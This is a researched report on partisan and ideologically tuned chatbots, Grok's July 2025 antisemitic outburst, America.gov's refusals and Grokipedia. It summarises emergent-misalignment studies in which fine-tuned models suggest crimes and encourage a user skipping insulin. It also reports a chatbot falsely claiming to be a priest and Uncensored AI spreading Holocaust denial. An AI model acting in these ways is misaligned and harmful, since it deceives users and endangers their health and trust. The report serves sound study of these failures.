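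For Axios' *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources* (2025), a reporter asked Truth Social's Truth Search AI and Perplexity's public site the same seven questions. Fox News was the most common source, or the only one, in every Truth Search AI answer. The public site drew on Wikipedia, Reddit, NPR and others, and shared no sources with Truth Search AI.

Genetic Literacy Project's *Truth Social rolled out an AI Chatbot* excerpts another reporter's account of dozens of tests, in which the tool highlighted only seven outlets: Fox News, Fox Business, The Washington Times, The Epoch Times, Breitbart, Newsmax and Just the News. The tool had advised the same reporter to read news from across the political spectrum. CJR's *Going Nuclear* (2026) found a similar pattern in May 2026, when a question about the war with Iran returned ten sources, all from Fox News.

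The restriction affected the citations much more than the answers, which Axios found generally similar on the two sites. *New chatbot on Trump's Truth Social platform keeps contradicting him* (Harwell, 2025) reports tests for the Washington Post in which the tool said that tariffs are a tax on Americans and that the 2020 election was not stolen. When asked to name the best president, it said that Barack Obama had the highest favourability of any living president in recent polls, and cited a Fox News article. The Bulwark, a political site critical of Trump, got similar results. One answer, reproduced in Mediaite's *Truth Social's New AI Tool Hammers Trump*, said that American businesses and consumers bear most of the cost of tariffs.

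Conservative news outlets still report election results and opinion polls, so a library of their articles contains many facts that Trump disputes. The model also retains knowledge from its training. A narrower library, perhaps one of only opinion columns, might produce an assistant that agrees with him more often.

Chatbots can also restrict their sources without a partisan aim. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, offers a chatbot that answers only from some 12,000 sites it considers reliable. People who distrust NewsGuard's ratings will think its list is as slanted as Truth Social's, although NewsGuard's is much longer and includes opinion sites of various political leanings.

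Religious groups use the technique too. Magisterium AI, made by the company Longbeard, answers questions about Catholic teaching from a library of Church documents. The apologetics group Catholic Answers relied more on a character, introducing a chatbot called Father Justin in April 2024. The group removed the title "Father" within days because the chatbot had been telling users it was a real priest.

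Gloo's chatbot apparently adapts more to its users. Dennis Petri, a scholar of religious freedom, writes in Christian Daily International's *The danger of trusting a chatbot with the right opinions* that it adjusts its spiritual answers to what the user already believes. If so, a Baptist and a Catholic might get different answers about baptism from it, whereas a chatbot tied to one catechism would give them the same answer. Petri reports no tests, however, and does not explain how the chatbot works.

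### Uncensored AI

Uncensored AI is advertised as offering "unfiltered information", with no mention of a political side. Thomas and Schumann (2026), in *Uncensored AI*, tested it for the broadcaster Euronews with questions about common European conspiracy theories. It called the great replacement a "documented policy" in the European Union, denied that the Nazis had murdered people in gas chambers at Auschwitz and claimed that the EU rigs its members' elections. Many answers contained swearing, and one called the reader "sheep".

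NewsGuard found the chatbot making false claims about the United States, including that Israeli agents killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk and that Trump staged attempts on his own life. NewsGuard has a competing product, but Euronews' separate tests support its findings. Influencers posted screenshots of the claims on X as if they were independent evidence.

Thomas and Schumann also found that the same question sometimes produced a more nuanced answer, so anyone who wants a screenshot of a shocking answer can repeat the question until they get one. The variation also makes it harder to tell whether Uncensored AI's makers fine-tuned a model on conspiracist material or prompted an ordinary one to talk like a conspiracy theorist.

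### Why most known cases lean right

Most publicly known partisan chatbots are conservative, far-right or conspiracist. Their nearest left-wing counterparts are research models, such as the left-wing version of Bielik, and characters like Far-Left Helen, which a far-right company made. The imbalance may be partly because reporters and researchers who cover extremism and disinformation found many of these cases, and they would have little reason to write about a small socialist model on Hugging Face.

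Demand for partisan chatbots probably also differs between conservatives and progressives. Petri argues that a model trained on mainstream data will seem biased to anyone who feels the mainstream has moved away from them. He considers the complaint understandable, but he declined an invitation to help train a conservative chatbot because he wants tools that show him when he is wrong. Progressives have less reason to build their own chatbot if the standard ones already lean their way, as most did in Rozado's tests.

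Parts of the far right have another reason to want uncensored models. They believe in what they call "Tay's Law", which holds that any sufficiently advanced AI becomes a white supremacist unless its developers prevent it, and they expect that removing a model's safeguards will prove them right. Koblentz-Stenzler traces the idea to Microsoft's Tay. That episode is poor evidence of how a model would behave by itself, because 4chan users had coordinated to feed Tay offensive material.

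Kagan-Kans (2026) offers a cultural explanation in *The left is missing out on AI*. He argues that much of the left has refused to take AI seriously and treats language models as elaborate autocomplete. He finds versions of this view in The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and N+1. He also quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who thinks the left has "completely abdicated" its role in discussing humanity's long-term future.

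Someone who thinks language models are worthless, or objects to their existence, is unlikely to fine-tune one. This is an inference from Kagan-Kans' essay, which is about public debate. It also can't explain the lack of centre-left chatbots, since plenty of moderate Democrats work in the technology industry. The political lean of the standard models seems to explain that absence better.

### Grok in July 2025

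Elon Musk's company xAI trained its own model, Grok, and presents it as politically neutral, but Musk has repeatedly objected to its answers. According to PolitiFact, X users discovered in February 2025 that somebody had manipulated Grok to not name Musk when asked who spreads misinformation. In May, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt.

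In June 2025, Grok answered that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that on the weekend of 5 July, xAI added instructions for Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided it could substantiate them.

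On 8 July, Grok began posting antisemitic messages on X. It called itself "MechaHitler" and linked a Jewish surname to anti-white hatred. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, it named Adolf Hitler. xAI deleted many of the posts, removed the line about politically incorrect claims and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text.

xAI gave its own explanation a few days later, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces. A software update late on 7 July had accidentally restored some old instructions, and it stayed live for 16 hours. Engineers ran experiments in which they removed parts of the instructions to see which ones caused the behaviour. They blamed three lines, which told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to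 reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. As a result, Grok copied the hatred in the threads it joined.

The timing supports this account, because the antisemitic outburst followed the Monday night update, not the weekend's. But the weekend's instructions were still in force, and xAI didn't address in its apology whether they had made the outburst worse. A few sentences of instructions were enough to produce the behaviour, whether or not the weekend's contributed.

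To measure how much xAI's instructions had moved Grok's politics, The New York Times asked it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, under the various system prompts xAI had used. Under the 11 July prompt, more than half the answers had moved to the right, mainly on the government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

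xAI also sells businesses a version of Grok without these instructions. It gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. So the public version's slant came largely from its instructions, which could make Grok more conservative on average but had unwanted effects on particular subjects.

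### America.gov in September 2026

America.gov is a US government information service that President Trump launched on 29 September 2026. The government doesn't offer it as a partisan chatbot, but it belongs here because its answers conflicted with the president's claims. The White House's National Design Studio built it using Grok and Google's Gemini, and it draws its answers from about 29,000 government websites (Stan, 2026, *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*).

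Associated Press reporters tested the America.gov chatbot on launch day with questions on which Trump disputes the usual answer (Weissert, 2026, *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*). It answered that official sources show no widespread fraud that changed the 2020 result, attributed recent global warming largely to human emissions, and cited the constitutional amendment that bars anyone from being elected president more than twice. While Trump was still speaking at the launch, it began declining to answer "political questions", including whether he had been impeached.

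The refusals were inconsistent. In *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, Lotz (2026) reports that the chatbot refused her questions the next morning about the election, the Capitol riot and Barack Obama's birthplace. It also refused an editor in New Jersey, but told a colleague in Arkansas that Joe Biden had won by 306 electoral votes to 232. When Lotz published her article that afternoon, she was getting direct answers again. While the chatbot was refusing questions about election fraud on 30 September, it still rejected Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever, according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

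No public evidence establishes who or what caused the refusals. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, told Lotz that a model might answer or refuse a borderline political question by chance. Gemini and Grok might also handle the same question differently, and the site can reuse a stored answer for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs an organization that evaluates AI, agreed that chance could be responsible but thought the restrictions might also be aligning the answers with what Trump or his party wants.

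Chance and stored answers could explain why colleagues in different states got different answers on the same morning. They are a weaker explanation for the refusals that appeared partway through the launch event, on questions that had embarrassed the president. A hurried change to the chatbot's instructions seems more likely, though the White House hasn't confirmed one. It is also easier to make such a chatbot refuse a question than answer it falsely, because the government's own web pages contradict the false answer.

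### Which of them are forks

Few of these chatbots are forks in the full sense. R1 1776 and GPT-4chan are the clearest cases, but neither is a good example of a community-tuned model, because a company made R1 1776 and one man made GPT-4chan as a prank.

Truth Social and the US government rely on models that other companies control, so their chatbots aren't forks. Grok is closer to a captured encyclopedia. Gab and Uncensored AI may have tuned their own copies of a model, or they may have only written prompts.

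Enoch is probably the closest match to an ideological fork of Wikipedia. Adams has his own movement, his own archive of articles and a model that runs on his followers' phones, where no outside company can alter it or switch it off.

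## What ideological tuning does to a model's accuracy and conduct

Ruwiki's editors changed fewer than 2% of the pages they copied from Wikipedia. If tuned models behave like forks, their errors should be concentrated in the subjects their makers care about, and their answers on subjects like chemistry or cooking should be as good as the original model's. The experiments support the prediction about where errors occur better than the prediction that other answers stay as good.

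### How slanted text passes into software

The most direct evidence that an encyclopedia's slant can pass into software comes from China. Baidu Baike, owned by the search company Baidu, is a rival of the Chinese Wikipedia and had 16 times as many entries in 2019. Reviewers check every edit before it appears, and pages on sensitive political subjects may cite only state media. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compared word embeddings that other researchers had trained on the two encyclopedias. A word embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, 300 in this case, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists.

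For each word w on a subject such as democracy, they calculated

association(w) = average cos(w, favourable words) − average cos(w, unfavourable words)

The cosine (cos) is higher when two lists are more alike. If "election" has an average cosine of 0.3 with words like "stability" and 0.2 with words like "chaos", its association is the difference, 0.1. A lower figure in the other encyclopedia's embeddings would mean that "election" is associated less favorably there. Yang and Roberts averaged the associations for each subject, subtracted Wikipedia's average from Baidu Baike's and divided by the standard deviation. By convention, a result of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

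The difference was −0.62 for freedom, −0.50 for democracy and +1.05 for the Chinese Communist Party when measured against words for stability and chaos. With a general dictionary of good and bad words, the difference for freedom disappeared but the other two remained. Dissidents didn't clearly fit the pattern, probably because Baidu Baike contains too little about them for software to learn a slant.

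Yang and Roberts then trained programs to classify news headlines as positive or negative, changing only the embeddings. The best program was right 82.84% of the time with Baidu Baike's embeddings and 81.60% with Wikipedia's. But a test of overall accuracy would have missed how the programs differed on particular topics. The Baidu Baike versions rated headlines about freedom and protest more negatively, and headlines about people the party honours more positively. One of them gave a negative label to a headline in which Taiwan's president hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy.

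The study can't separate the effects of censorship from those of other differences between the two sites, such as who chooses to write for them. Word embeddings are also an old technology, and a modern model learns from a far larger mixture of text. Still, Trokhymovych and colleagues note that Ruwiki's founder has announced plans to train language models on its articles, so the question has practical importance for Russia. A model also trained on the Russian Wikipedia would learn from both versions of each changed page, and it is hard to guess which would influence it more.

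Training on partisan text can also change what a model flags as hate speech or misinformation. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Feng, Park and colleagues continued pretraining RoBERTa, a small model from 2019, on left-leaning or right-leaning news or Reddit posts, after filtering out hateful material. They then trained each version on the same examples to detect hate speech and misinformation.

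Overall accuracy changed little. At detecting misinformation, the original model scored 88.8%, the version trained on left-leaning news 88.6%, and the version trained on right-leaning Reddit posts 86.0%. The versions differed more in which errors they made. Left-leaning versions were better at catching false claims from right-leaning outlets and worse at catching those from CNN and The New York Times, while right-leaning versions did the opposite. Left-leaning versions were also better at detecting hate speech against Black people, and right-leaning ones at detecting hate speech against white people, by a point or two.

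Partisan editors similarly check a text more carefully when they dislike its conclusion. Combining the partisan versions raised accuracy on misinformation to 90.9%, higher than any single version. Combining models often improves accuracy whatever their politics, so this gain may not reflect the same effect as Wikipedia's politically mixed teams.

### Newer audits of tuned models

RoBERTa could classify text but not hold a conversation. In *A Multi-Dimensional Audit of Politically Aligned Large Language Models*, Korver, Mostagir and Reda (2026) tested chatbots, including the left-wing and right-wing versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B from the PoliTune project. They compared these versions with seven models that they instructed to act as a left-wing or right-wing person. Two of the three researchers had worked on PoliTune.

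They tested accuracy with TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. They chose 90 politically sensitive questions, on topics such as religion, stereotypes and conspiracies, and 169 questions on general political knowledge, such as law and economics. Models with more right-wing opinions tended to answer fewer of the sensitive questions correctly, with correlations between −0.51 and −0.60 depending on the measure of opinion. Accuracy on general political knowledge had almost no relationship to opinion. So far, these results match what the encyclopedia forks would predict.

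However, the tuned models also lost accuracy on logic questions unrelated to politics. The right-wing Mistral's score fell from 50.62% to 26.59%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The left-wing Llama's score fell from 61.10% to 51.21%, while the right-wing Llama's barely fell. Encyclopedia forks such as Ruwiki don't have this problem, because rewriting the article on Crimea cannot make the article on chess worse.

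Since the largest losses were on the right for one model and on the left for the other, politics alone can't explain them. Korver and colleagues blame the social media training data, which nobody had checked for factual accuracy. All the tuned models in the audit used this source, so a group with more carefully checked examples might avoid the damage.

The audit also examined how models treat political opponents. Each model completed descriptions of ordinary Americans that were identical except for the word "liberal" or "conservative", and the researchers scored the difference in tone from −10 (kinder to liberals) to 10 (kinder to conservatives). Llama 3 8B scored −1.62 when told to be left-wing and 1.50 when told to be right-wing, while the tuned versions scored only −0.50 and 1.00. GPT-4.1, a much larger model, reached −3.25 and 3.38 through instructions alone. Tuning therefore doesn't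 inevitably produce contempt for the other side, and a system prompt can produce more of it than tuning does.

A community can also get the opposite of what it expects from tuning a model. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) compared Google's Gemma 3 12B with three versions adapted by other developers: Lapa and MamayLM for Ukrainian users and Saiga for Russian ones. For each of ten disputes about Ukraine, the models were asked to divide 100% between the internationally recognized account and the Russian government's.

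When asked in Russian, with a long prompt that required ranked arguments, Saiga gave the recognized account 78% on average, MamayLM 77.5%, the original Gemma 70% and Lapa 50.5%. On whether Ukraine has a "Nazi regime", Lapa gave the recognized account 30% and Saiga 95%. The two models listed similar facts, but Saiga classed the Russian claims as propaganda, while Lapa treated them as a respectable school of history.

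Kamińska and Klynina call this a paradox of fine-tuning. MamayLM weakens that description, because it was also meant for Ukrainians and did about as well as Saiga. The problem may be specific to Lapa, whose training text perhaps included little political history. The percentages also aren't very stable. When asked whether Ukrainians are a distinct nation, Gemma gave a long answer concluding that the evidence for the recognized account was stronger, but then gave that account 35%. It gave 75% when the prompt was shorter and conversational. These models were also adapted to a language rather than tuned to teach a worldview, so they are better evidence about unplanned effects than about what a determined group could do.

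The models' answers held steady on some subjects. All four gave the recognized account of Crimea's annexation exactly 75% of the time in Russian, and Lapa never went below 60% on the massacre at Bucha. The researchers suggest that abundant legal and forensic documents in the training data keep these answers stable. If they are right, Ruwiki's staff could easily relabel a Ukrainian bay as Russian, however many documents contradict them, but light tuning may not change a fact that appears thousands of times in the training data.

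### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that training a model on a single task can change its behavior on unrelated ones (published in Nature in 2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The tuned model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

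Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect and extended it to bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and gave each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They tested the tuned models on 44 unrelated prompts and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

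Training on wrong answers in any field tested caused broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than comically wrong advice.

Rates of misaligned answers depend on the model and the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 27.7% of the judged answers from one 14-billion-parameter model were misaligned after narrow training on bad advice. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven from question to question. Researchers choose test prompts that are likely to expose a problem, so ordinary users would probably see misaligned answers less often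 than researchers do.

The leading explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, including villains, and that training on bad answers strengthens the villainous character rather than a single bad habit. Wang and colleagues found patterns of internal activity that correspond to such characters. Amplifying one that they call a "toxic persona" made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it in the tuned models reduced misalignment. Nadaf blocked a similar structure throughout training and reduced the rate of misalignment from 27.7% to zero, but the model then learned the narrow behaviour less well.

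The form of the training examples seems to matter as much as their content. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for those most closely connected with these characters and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on the documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on machine-written questions and answers with the same content did. This suggests that tuning a model on a group's own forum posts is less risky than first having another model turn the posts into questions and answers, as several political projects have done.

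The damage is also fairly easy to repair. Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment caused by insecure code with about 200 harmless examples.

### Whether political tuning spreads in the same way

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) is the closest test of this question. The researchers wrote 200 questions about economics and had a model answer them from a free-market or left-wing position. The answers were in dry, academic prose, mentioned no parties or politicians, and passed OpenAI's checks for harmful training data. The researchers tuned GPT-4.1 on each set of answers, then asked it about subjects missing from the training data, such as criminal justice and the environment. A separate copy of GPT-4.1 placed each response on a 100-point political scale. The researchers repeated the test with smaller training sets that a business might use.

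| Training answers | Number | Average shift on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Economics, free-market | 200 | 18.6 points right |
| Economics, left-wing | 200 | 16.8 points left |
| Business and finance advice, right-leaning | 62 | 13.5 points right |
| Business and finance advice, left-leaning | 62 | 13.1 points left |
| Workplace advice with an emphasis on systemic discrimination | 50 | 15.2 points left |

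Training on answers about music also shifted the model's politics, depending on whether the answers favoured country or pop and hip-hop. The model's answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, hardly changed after the economics training.

The direction of these shifts is well established, since judges from three other companies agreed closely with the first. The size of the shifts is less certain. With the same economics training, Gemma 3 12B moved only 4 points right when tuned right and 9 points left when tuned left. On OpinionsQA, an independent test based on survey questions, GPT-4.1's partisan score was 0.05 before tuning, 0.01 after right-leaning tuning and 0.07 after left-leaning tuning.

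The tuning mostly spread a consistent ideology rather than malice, but some answers were extreme. One free-market version produced the claim that genes explain most of the gap in average IQ scores between Black and white people, a claim the researchers class as pseudoscience. When asked for the best case for violent revolution, the left-wing version produced an argument that redistributing power usually takes violence or a credible threat of it.

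The researchers also scored answers to leading questions from 0 (nothing extreme) to 1. The free-market version's score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on questions that invited far-right views and from 0.11 to 0.31 on questions that invited far-left ones. A shift to the right alone shouldn't raise the far-left score, so part of the change looks like a general loss of restraint.

A second study, *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025), found a similar spread from one political topic to six others. It traced the spread to "general political neurons", units inside the model that affect its position on every topic, and proposed freezing them during tuning.

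One reason so few examples are enough may be that the model already contains the partisan patterns. *The Neutral Mask* (Wendy K., 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training and found that post-training kept the model's internal distinction between the parties but disconnected it from the model's answers. Political tuning might restore the connection, but the study didn't test this.

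Political tuning therefore spreads, mainly to other political subjects and occasionally to extreme views. A model tuned on political content about taxes, for example, will probably shift on climate change as well. These experiments don't show political tuning making a model generally malicious, as tuning on insecure code can.

A group can limit how far the ideological shift spreads to other subjects. When Graham and colleagues added an equal number of ordinary assistant examples to the training data, the left-wing version kept about half of its shift, and the free-market version still differed clearly from the original model on only two of ten subjects. Putting five training examples in the system prompt instead of tuning the model reproduced most of the shift on economics, with much less effect on other subjects.

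### Whether accuracy limits ideological tuning

Hanania (2026) argues in an UnHerd column that nobody can make an AI that is worth using and also shares Elon Musk's view of politics. He reasons that intelligent people who have the same information and want the truth may still disagree, but less than two people picked at random, and that capable models should converge in the same way. He also thinks people pay for AI because they want accurate answers, so a badly slanted model would lose customers.

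Hanania's main example is Grok's praise of Hitler in July 2025, which he attributes to an attempt to build an "anti-woke" AI. The episode is weak evidence, because xAI traced it to a few lines of instructions, and a clumsy prompt shows little about what careful tuning could do. Hanania accepts that a capable model can play a partisan on request, but doubts that many people would choose to be brainwashed.

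The argument's technical claim is that a model can't learn falsehoods about one subject without getting worse at others. Graham and colleagues found one case that supports this. They trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 100 pseudoscientific answers about food safety, and its score on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, dropped by 16.2 percentage points. The model also became dangerously agreeable. When a user blamed diabetes on "blocked chakras" and described skipping insulin, it encouraged the belief.

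But all their other models stayed within one point of the original in arithmetic, including those that made the claims about race and revolution. One of these models was trained on accurate food-safety answers written in the style of a wellness magazine, and its score for challenging dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.58. Its users would have had no obvious sign that anything was wrong. School arithmetic is easy for a model like GPT-4.1, so the test could miss smaller losses, and the researchers didn't test models that reason at length before answering. Even so, moving a model away from the evidence doesn't seem to automatically weaken its reasoning. Korver and colleagues' right-wing Llama also kept nearly all its skill in logic.

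Some evidence suggests that models are hard to push to extremes of opinion. When Feng and colleagues increased the amount of partisan text they trained RoBERTa on and the number of passes over it, the model's economic views stayed near the centre. Bućan and colleagues found that the opinions of some much newer models stopped shifting as the instructions became more extreme. Both studies measured opinions, so neither shows that accuracy was the obstacle. A model can also reach a questionnaire's maximum score and still be able to become more extreme.

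Training a model to be accurate may itself push it towards one political side. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models, the text-scoring models that developers use to steer a chatbot's training, to score true statements above false ones. The training data came from four collections of facts with the political material removed. The models then scored 13,855 pairs of statements, each pair with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of 12 combinations of model size and collection, and the gap was usually wider in larger models.

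If learning the truth moves a model to the left, conservative tuning would have to work against that learning, which would fit the lower accuracy of right-wing models in the audit. But the lean varied by subject. It was strong on labour unions and climate, while on taxes and the death penalty the reward models preferred the conservative statements. Many of the statements were policy opinions, which facts alone can't prove. Fulay and colleagues looked for leftover political content and telltale differences in style, but neither explained most of the lean. The model may have learned in pretraining that scientific-sounding text and left-leaning text often appear together. The audit isn't fully independent evidence, because it measured accuracy with TruthfulQA, one of the four datasets that Fulay and colleagues used for training.

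The need for accuracy therefore seems to limit ideological tuning only loosely. A group that fills its examples with falsehoods risks making its model worse at everything, but one that relies on selective facts and a confident tone may lose very little. The limit is probably weakest on the contested subjects these groups care about most, because users have few chances to notice errors there. A false account of the war in Ukraine doesn't cause a visible failure the way faulty code does when it crashes a program.

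## Grokipedia, an encyclopedia rewritten by a language model

xAI launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles, which Grok had copied from Wikipedia, edited or written anew. It is both an ideological alternative to Wikipedia and the work of a language model, and researchers can compare its public pages with Wikipedia's directly.

xAI, not a community, chose Grokipedia's model and instructions, and readers can only suggest changes. McGrady (2025), in *With Grokipedia, Top-Down Control of Knowledge Is New Again*, regards it more as a return to an older form of control from above than as a successor to Wikipedia. Grokipedia is good evidence of how a language model changes an encyclopedia, but weaker evidence of how an aggrieved group would use such a model.

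### How Grok produced the articles

According to Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Musk said his programmers had told Grok to go through the million most popular Wikipedia articles and "add, modify, and delete". In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) give the most complete account of the result. They downloaded 883,858 articles, almost the whole site, within three days of the launch. Grokipedia had about 12% as many articles as the English Wikipedia, but the matching Wikipedia pages received 69% of Wikipedia's views that month.

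A notice at the foot of 56% of the articles said that the content was adapted from Wikipedia under its Creative Commons licence. These articles also had a public log of Grok's changes to Wikipedia's text. The other 44% had neither. Triedman and Mantzarlis suspect that xAI gave Grok two sets of instructions, one to follow Wikipedia closely and one to rewrite more freely.

The researchers couldn't trace individual edits, as Trokhymovych and colleagues had done with Ruwiki, because Grokipedia doesn't run on Wikipedia's software. Instead, they split every article into overlapping passages of 250 tokens, computed an embedding for each passage, and matched each Wikipedia passage with the most similar one in the corresponding Grokipedia article. Identical passages have a similarity of 1. The average similarity was 0.90 for articles with the licence notice and 0.77 for those without it.

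The notice is missing from some articles in which Grok copied Wikipedia's text. The article on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in India, for example, had no notice but opened with Wikipedia's sentences, including the mistake "Commissioned on 1996". Copying without credit appears to break the terms of Wikipedia's licence.

A high similarity score doesn't prove that Grok kept an article's slant. Ruwiki's editors changed only a word or two to describe a Ukrainian bay as being in Russia, and an edit that small would barely affect the score. The scores are better for finding articles that Grok rewrote heavily.

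### Which articles Grok rewrote

Grok rewrote articles on political and controversial subjects most. Triedman and Mantzarlis examined 2,056 articles that Wikipedia's editors list as controversial. Of these, 93.1% lacked the licence notice, compared with 44% of all articles. Their average similarity to Wikipedia was 0.73, compared with 0.82 for the rest. In a random sample of 30,000 articles, those on biography, history, politics and religion mostly lacked the notice, while those on biology, computing, sports and literature mostly had it.

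Taha Yasseri had already compared about 1,800 of Wikipedia's most-edited articles with their Grokipedia counterparts and found the Grokipedia versions highly derivative. In 2026, he and Mohammadi published a further paper in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, using the phrase "selective divergence" in its title to describe the pattern. Ruwiki also changed Wikipedia's content selectively, but it made far fewer changes. xAI could rework hundreds of thousands of articles before Grokipedia opened because a language model did the writing.

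Grok also rewrote Wikipedia's best articles more often than its short, unfinished ones. Wikipedia's editors have usually revised the best articles the most, so Grok may have discarded the edits that had made them less biased. Alternatively, the best articles may be the ones on popular subjects, which xAI most wanted to change.

Some of the rewriting has an obvious political direction. Wikipedia's introduction to George Floyd, whom a Minneapolis police officer murdered in 2020, focuses on the murder and the protests that followed. Grokipedia's introduction focuses on his criminal record and on riots that caused billions of dollars in damage, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk launches ‘anti-woke’ online encyclopedia powered by AI* (2025). Wikipedia's article on media bias in the United States starts with the history of partisan newspapers, while Grokipedia's defines the subject as an "empirically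 observed left-liberal slant" in mainstream news. PolitiFact reviewed a selection of articles and found that Grok's additions to Wikipedia's text lacked references, had references that didn't support them, or were misleading or opinionated.

Reporters look for striking examples, though, and other changes were harmless or helpful. Wikipedia lists the films of the Canadian actress Ellen David in one very long sentence, and Grok replaced it with a readable summary and a table.

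### What Grok cites

Wikipedia's editors keep a list that classifies 880 frequently discussed sources by reliability. Triedman and Mantzarlis used this list to compare Grokipedia's citations with Wikipedia's. People who distrust Wikipedia also distrust the list, so the researchers repeated the comparison with scores from 0 to 1 that combine several outside ratings of news sites.

| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
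|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing a blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Articles citing a blacklisted source, among those without the licence notice | 0.9% | 11.7% |
| Citations to sites with an outside score of at least 0.6 | 27.4% | 21.3% |

The figures for whole articles exaggerate the difference. Grokipedia has almost twice as many citations as Wikipedia, so its articles would be more likely to include at least one bad source even if its sources were just as reliable overall. But bad sources also make up a larger share of Grokipedia's citations. Its sources score worse on the outside ratings too, so the result probably doesn't only reflect the preferences of Wikipedia's editors. Neither list covers most of the sources that the two sites cite.

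Grokipedia rarely cites the worst sources, but it had 42 citations to Stormfront, a neo-Nazi forum, and 34 to the conspiracy site InfoWars, while Wikipedia had none to either. It also cites academic sites more, and they make up 19 of its 100 most-cited domains, compared with two of Wikipedia's. So Grok is less selective about sources in general, and its worst sources are worse than Wikipedia's.

Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 links in Grokipedia to conversations that X users had with Grok and then shared. One supports a sentence about Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister. The user in that conversation had asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him, and Grok had described some of its answer as speculative. A user can therefore prompt Grok to make a claim that later appears in Grokipedia with a footnote.

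Triedman also works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise, which sells access to Wikipedia's data. He and Mantzarlis published their data and code, so others can check the counts.

### How four models rated the two encyclopedias

An article's citations are weak evidence of whether it is fair. Vlahos and colleagues had the same four models rate Wikipedia's and Grokipedia's articles on 1,394 politicians, using the same five-point scale. One of the four was Grok 4, which belongs to the family of models that writes Grokipedia.

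| Judge | Grokipedia ratings that found bias | Wikipedia ratings that found bias |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 65.3% |
| Grok 4 | 34.4% | 30.0% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 20.8% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15.9% | 10.3% |
| All four | 39.0% | 29.7% |

All four judges found bias more often on Grokipedia, but their rates varied widely. Claude, made by Anthropic, rated most articles on both sites as biased, while DeepSeek rated very few as biased. The overall gap between the sites is 9 percentage points, and it would be about 6 without Claude.

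Grok's ratings differed least between the two sites, but they still favoured Wikipedia. Vlahos and colleagues conclude that the bias is in the articles and not just in the judges. Grok's result makes simple favouritism towards its own writing unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a preference that all four models share, perhaps for shorter or drier prose. The researchers had given the judges a definition of neutrality modelled on Wikipedia's rule, which might have favoured Wikipedia. When they removed it for a sample of 100 pairs, about 94% of the ratings kept the same direction.

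Politicians' ideology affected their treatment more on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. Grokipedia's rating rose by 0.221 points if a politician's party was one standard deviation further to the economic right. It fell by 0.095 points if the party was one standard deviation more supportive of LGBT equality, while Wikipedia's rating rose slightly. Grokipedia was also more favourable, by 0.119 points, to politicians from parties committed to democratic norms, so its treatment of politicians doesn't simply follow what the populist right supports.

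Vlahos and colleagues summarize two smaller studies consistent with this pattern. One scored six pairs of articles and found that both encyclopedias mostly used left-leaning framing, with Grokipedia modestly to the right of Wikipedia. The other compared the introductions of 395 pairs and found that Grokipedia's introductions on American politics were more flattering than Wikipedia's and emphasized conflict less.

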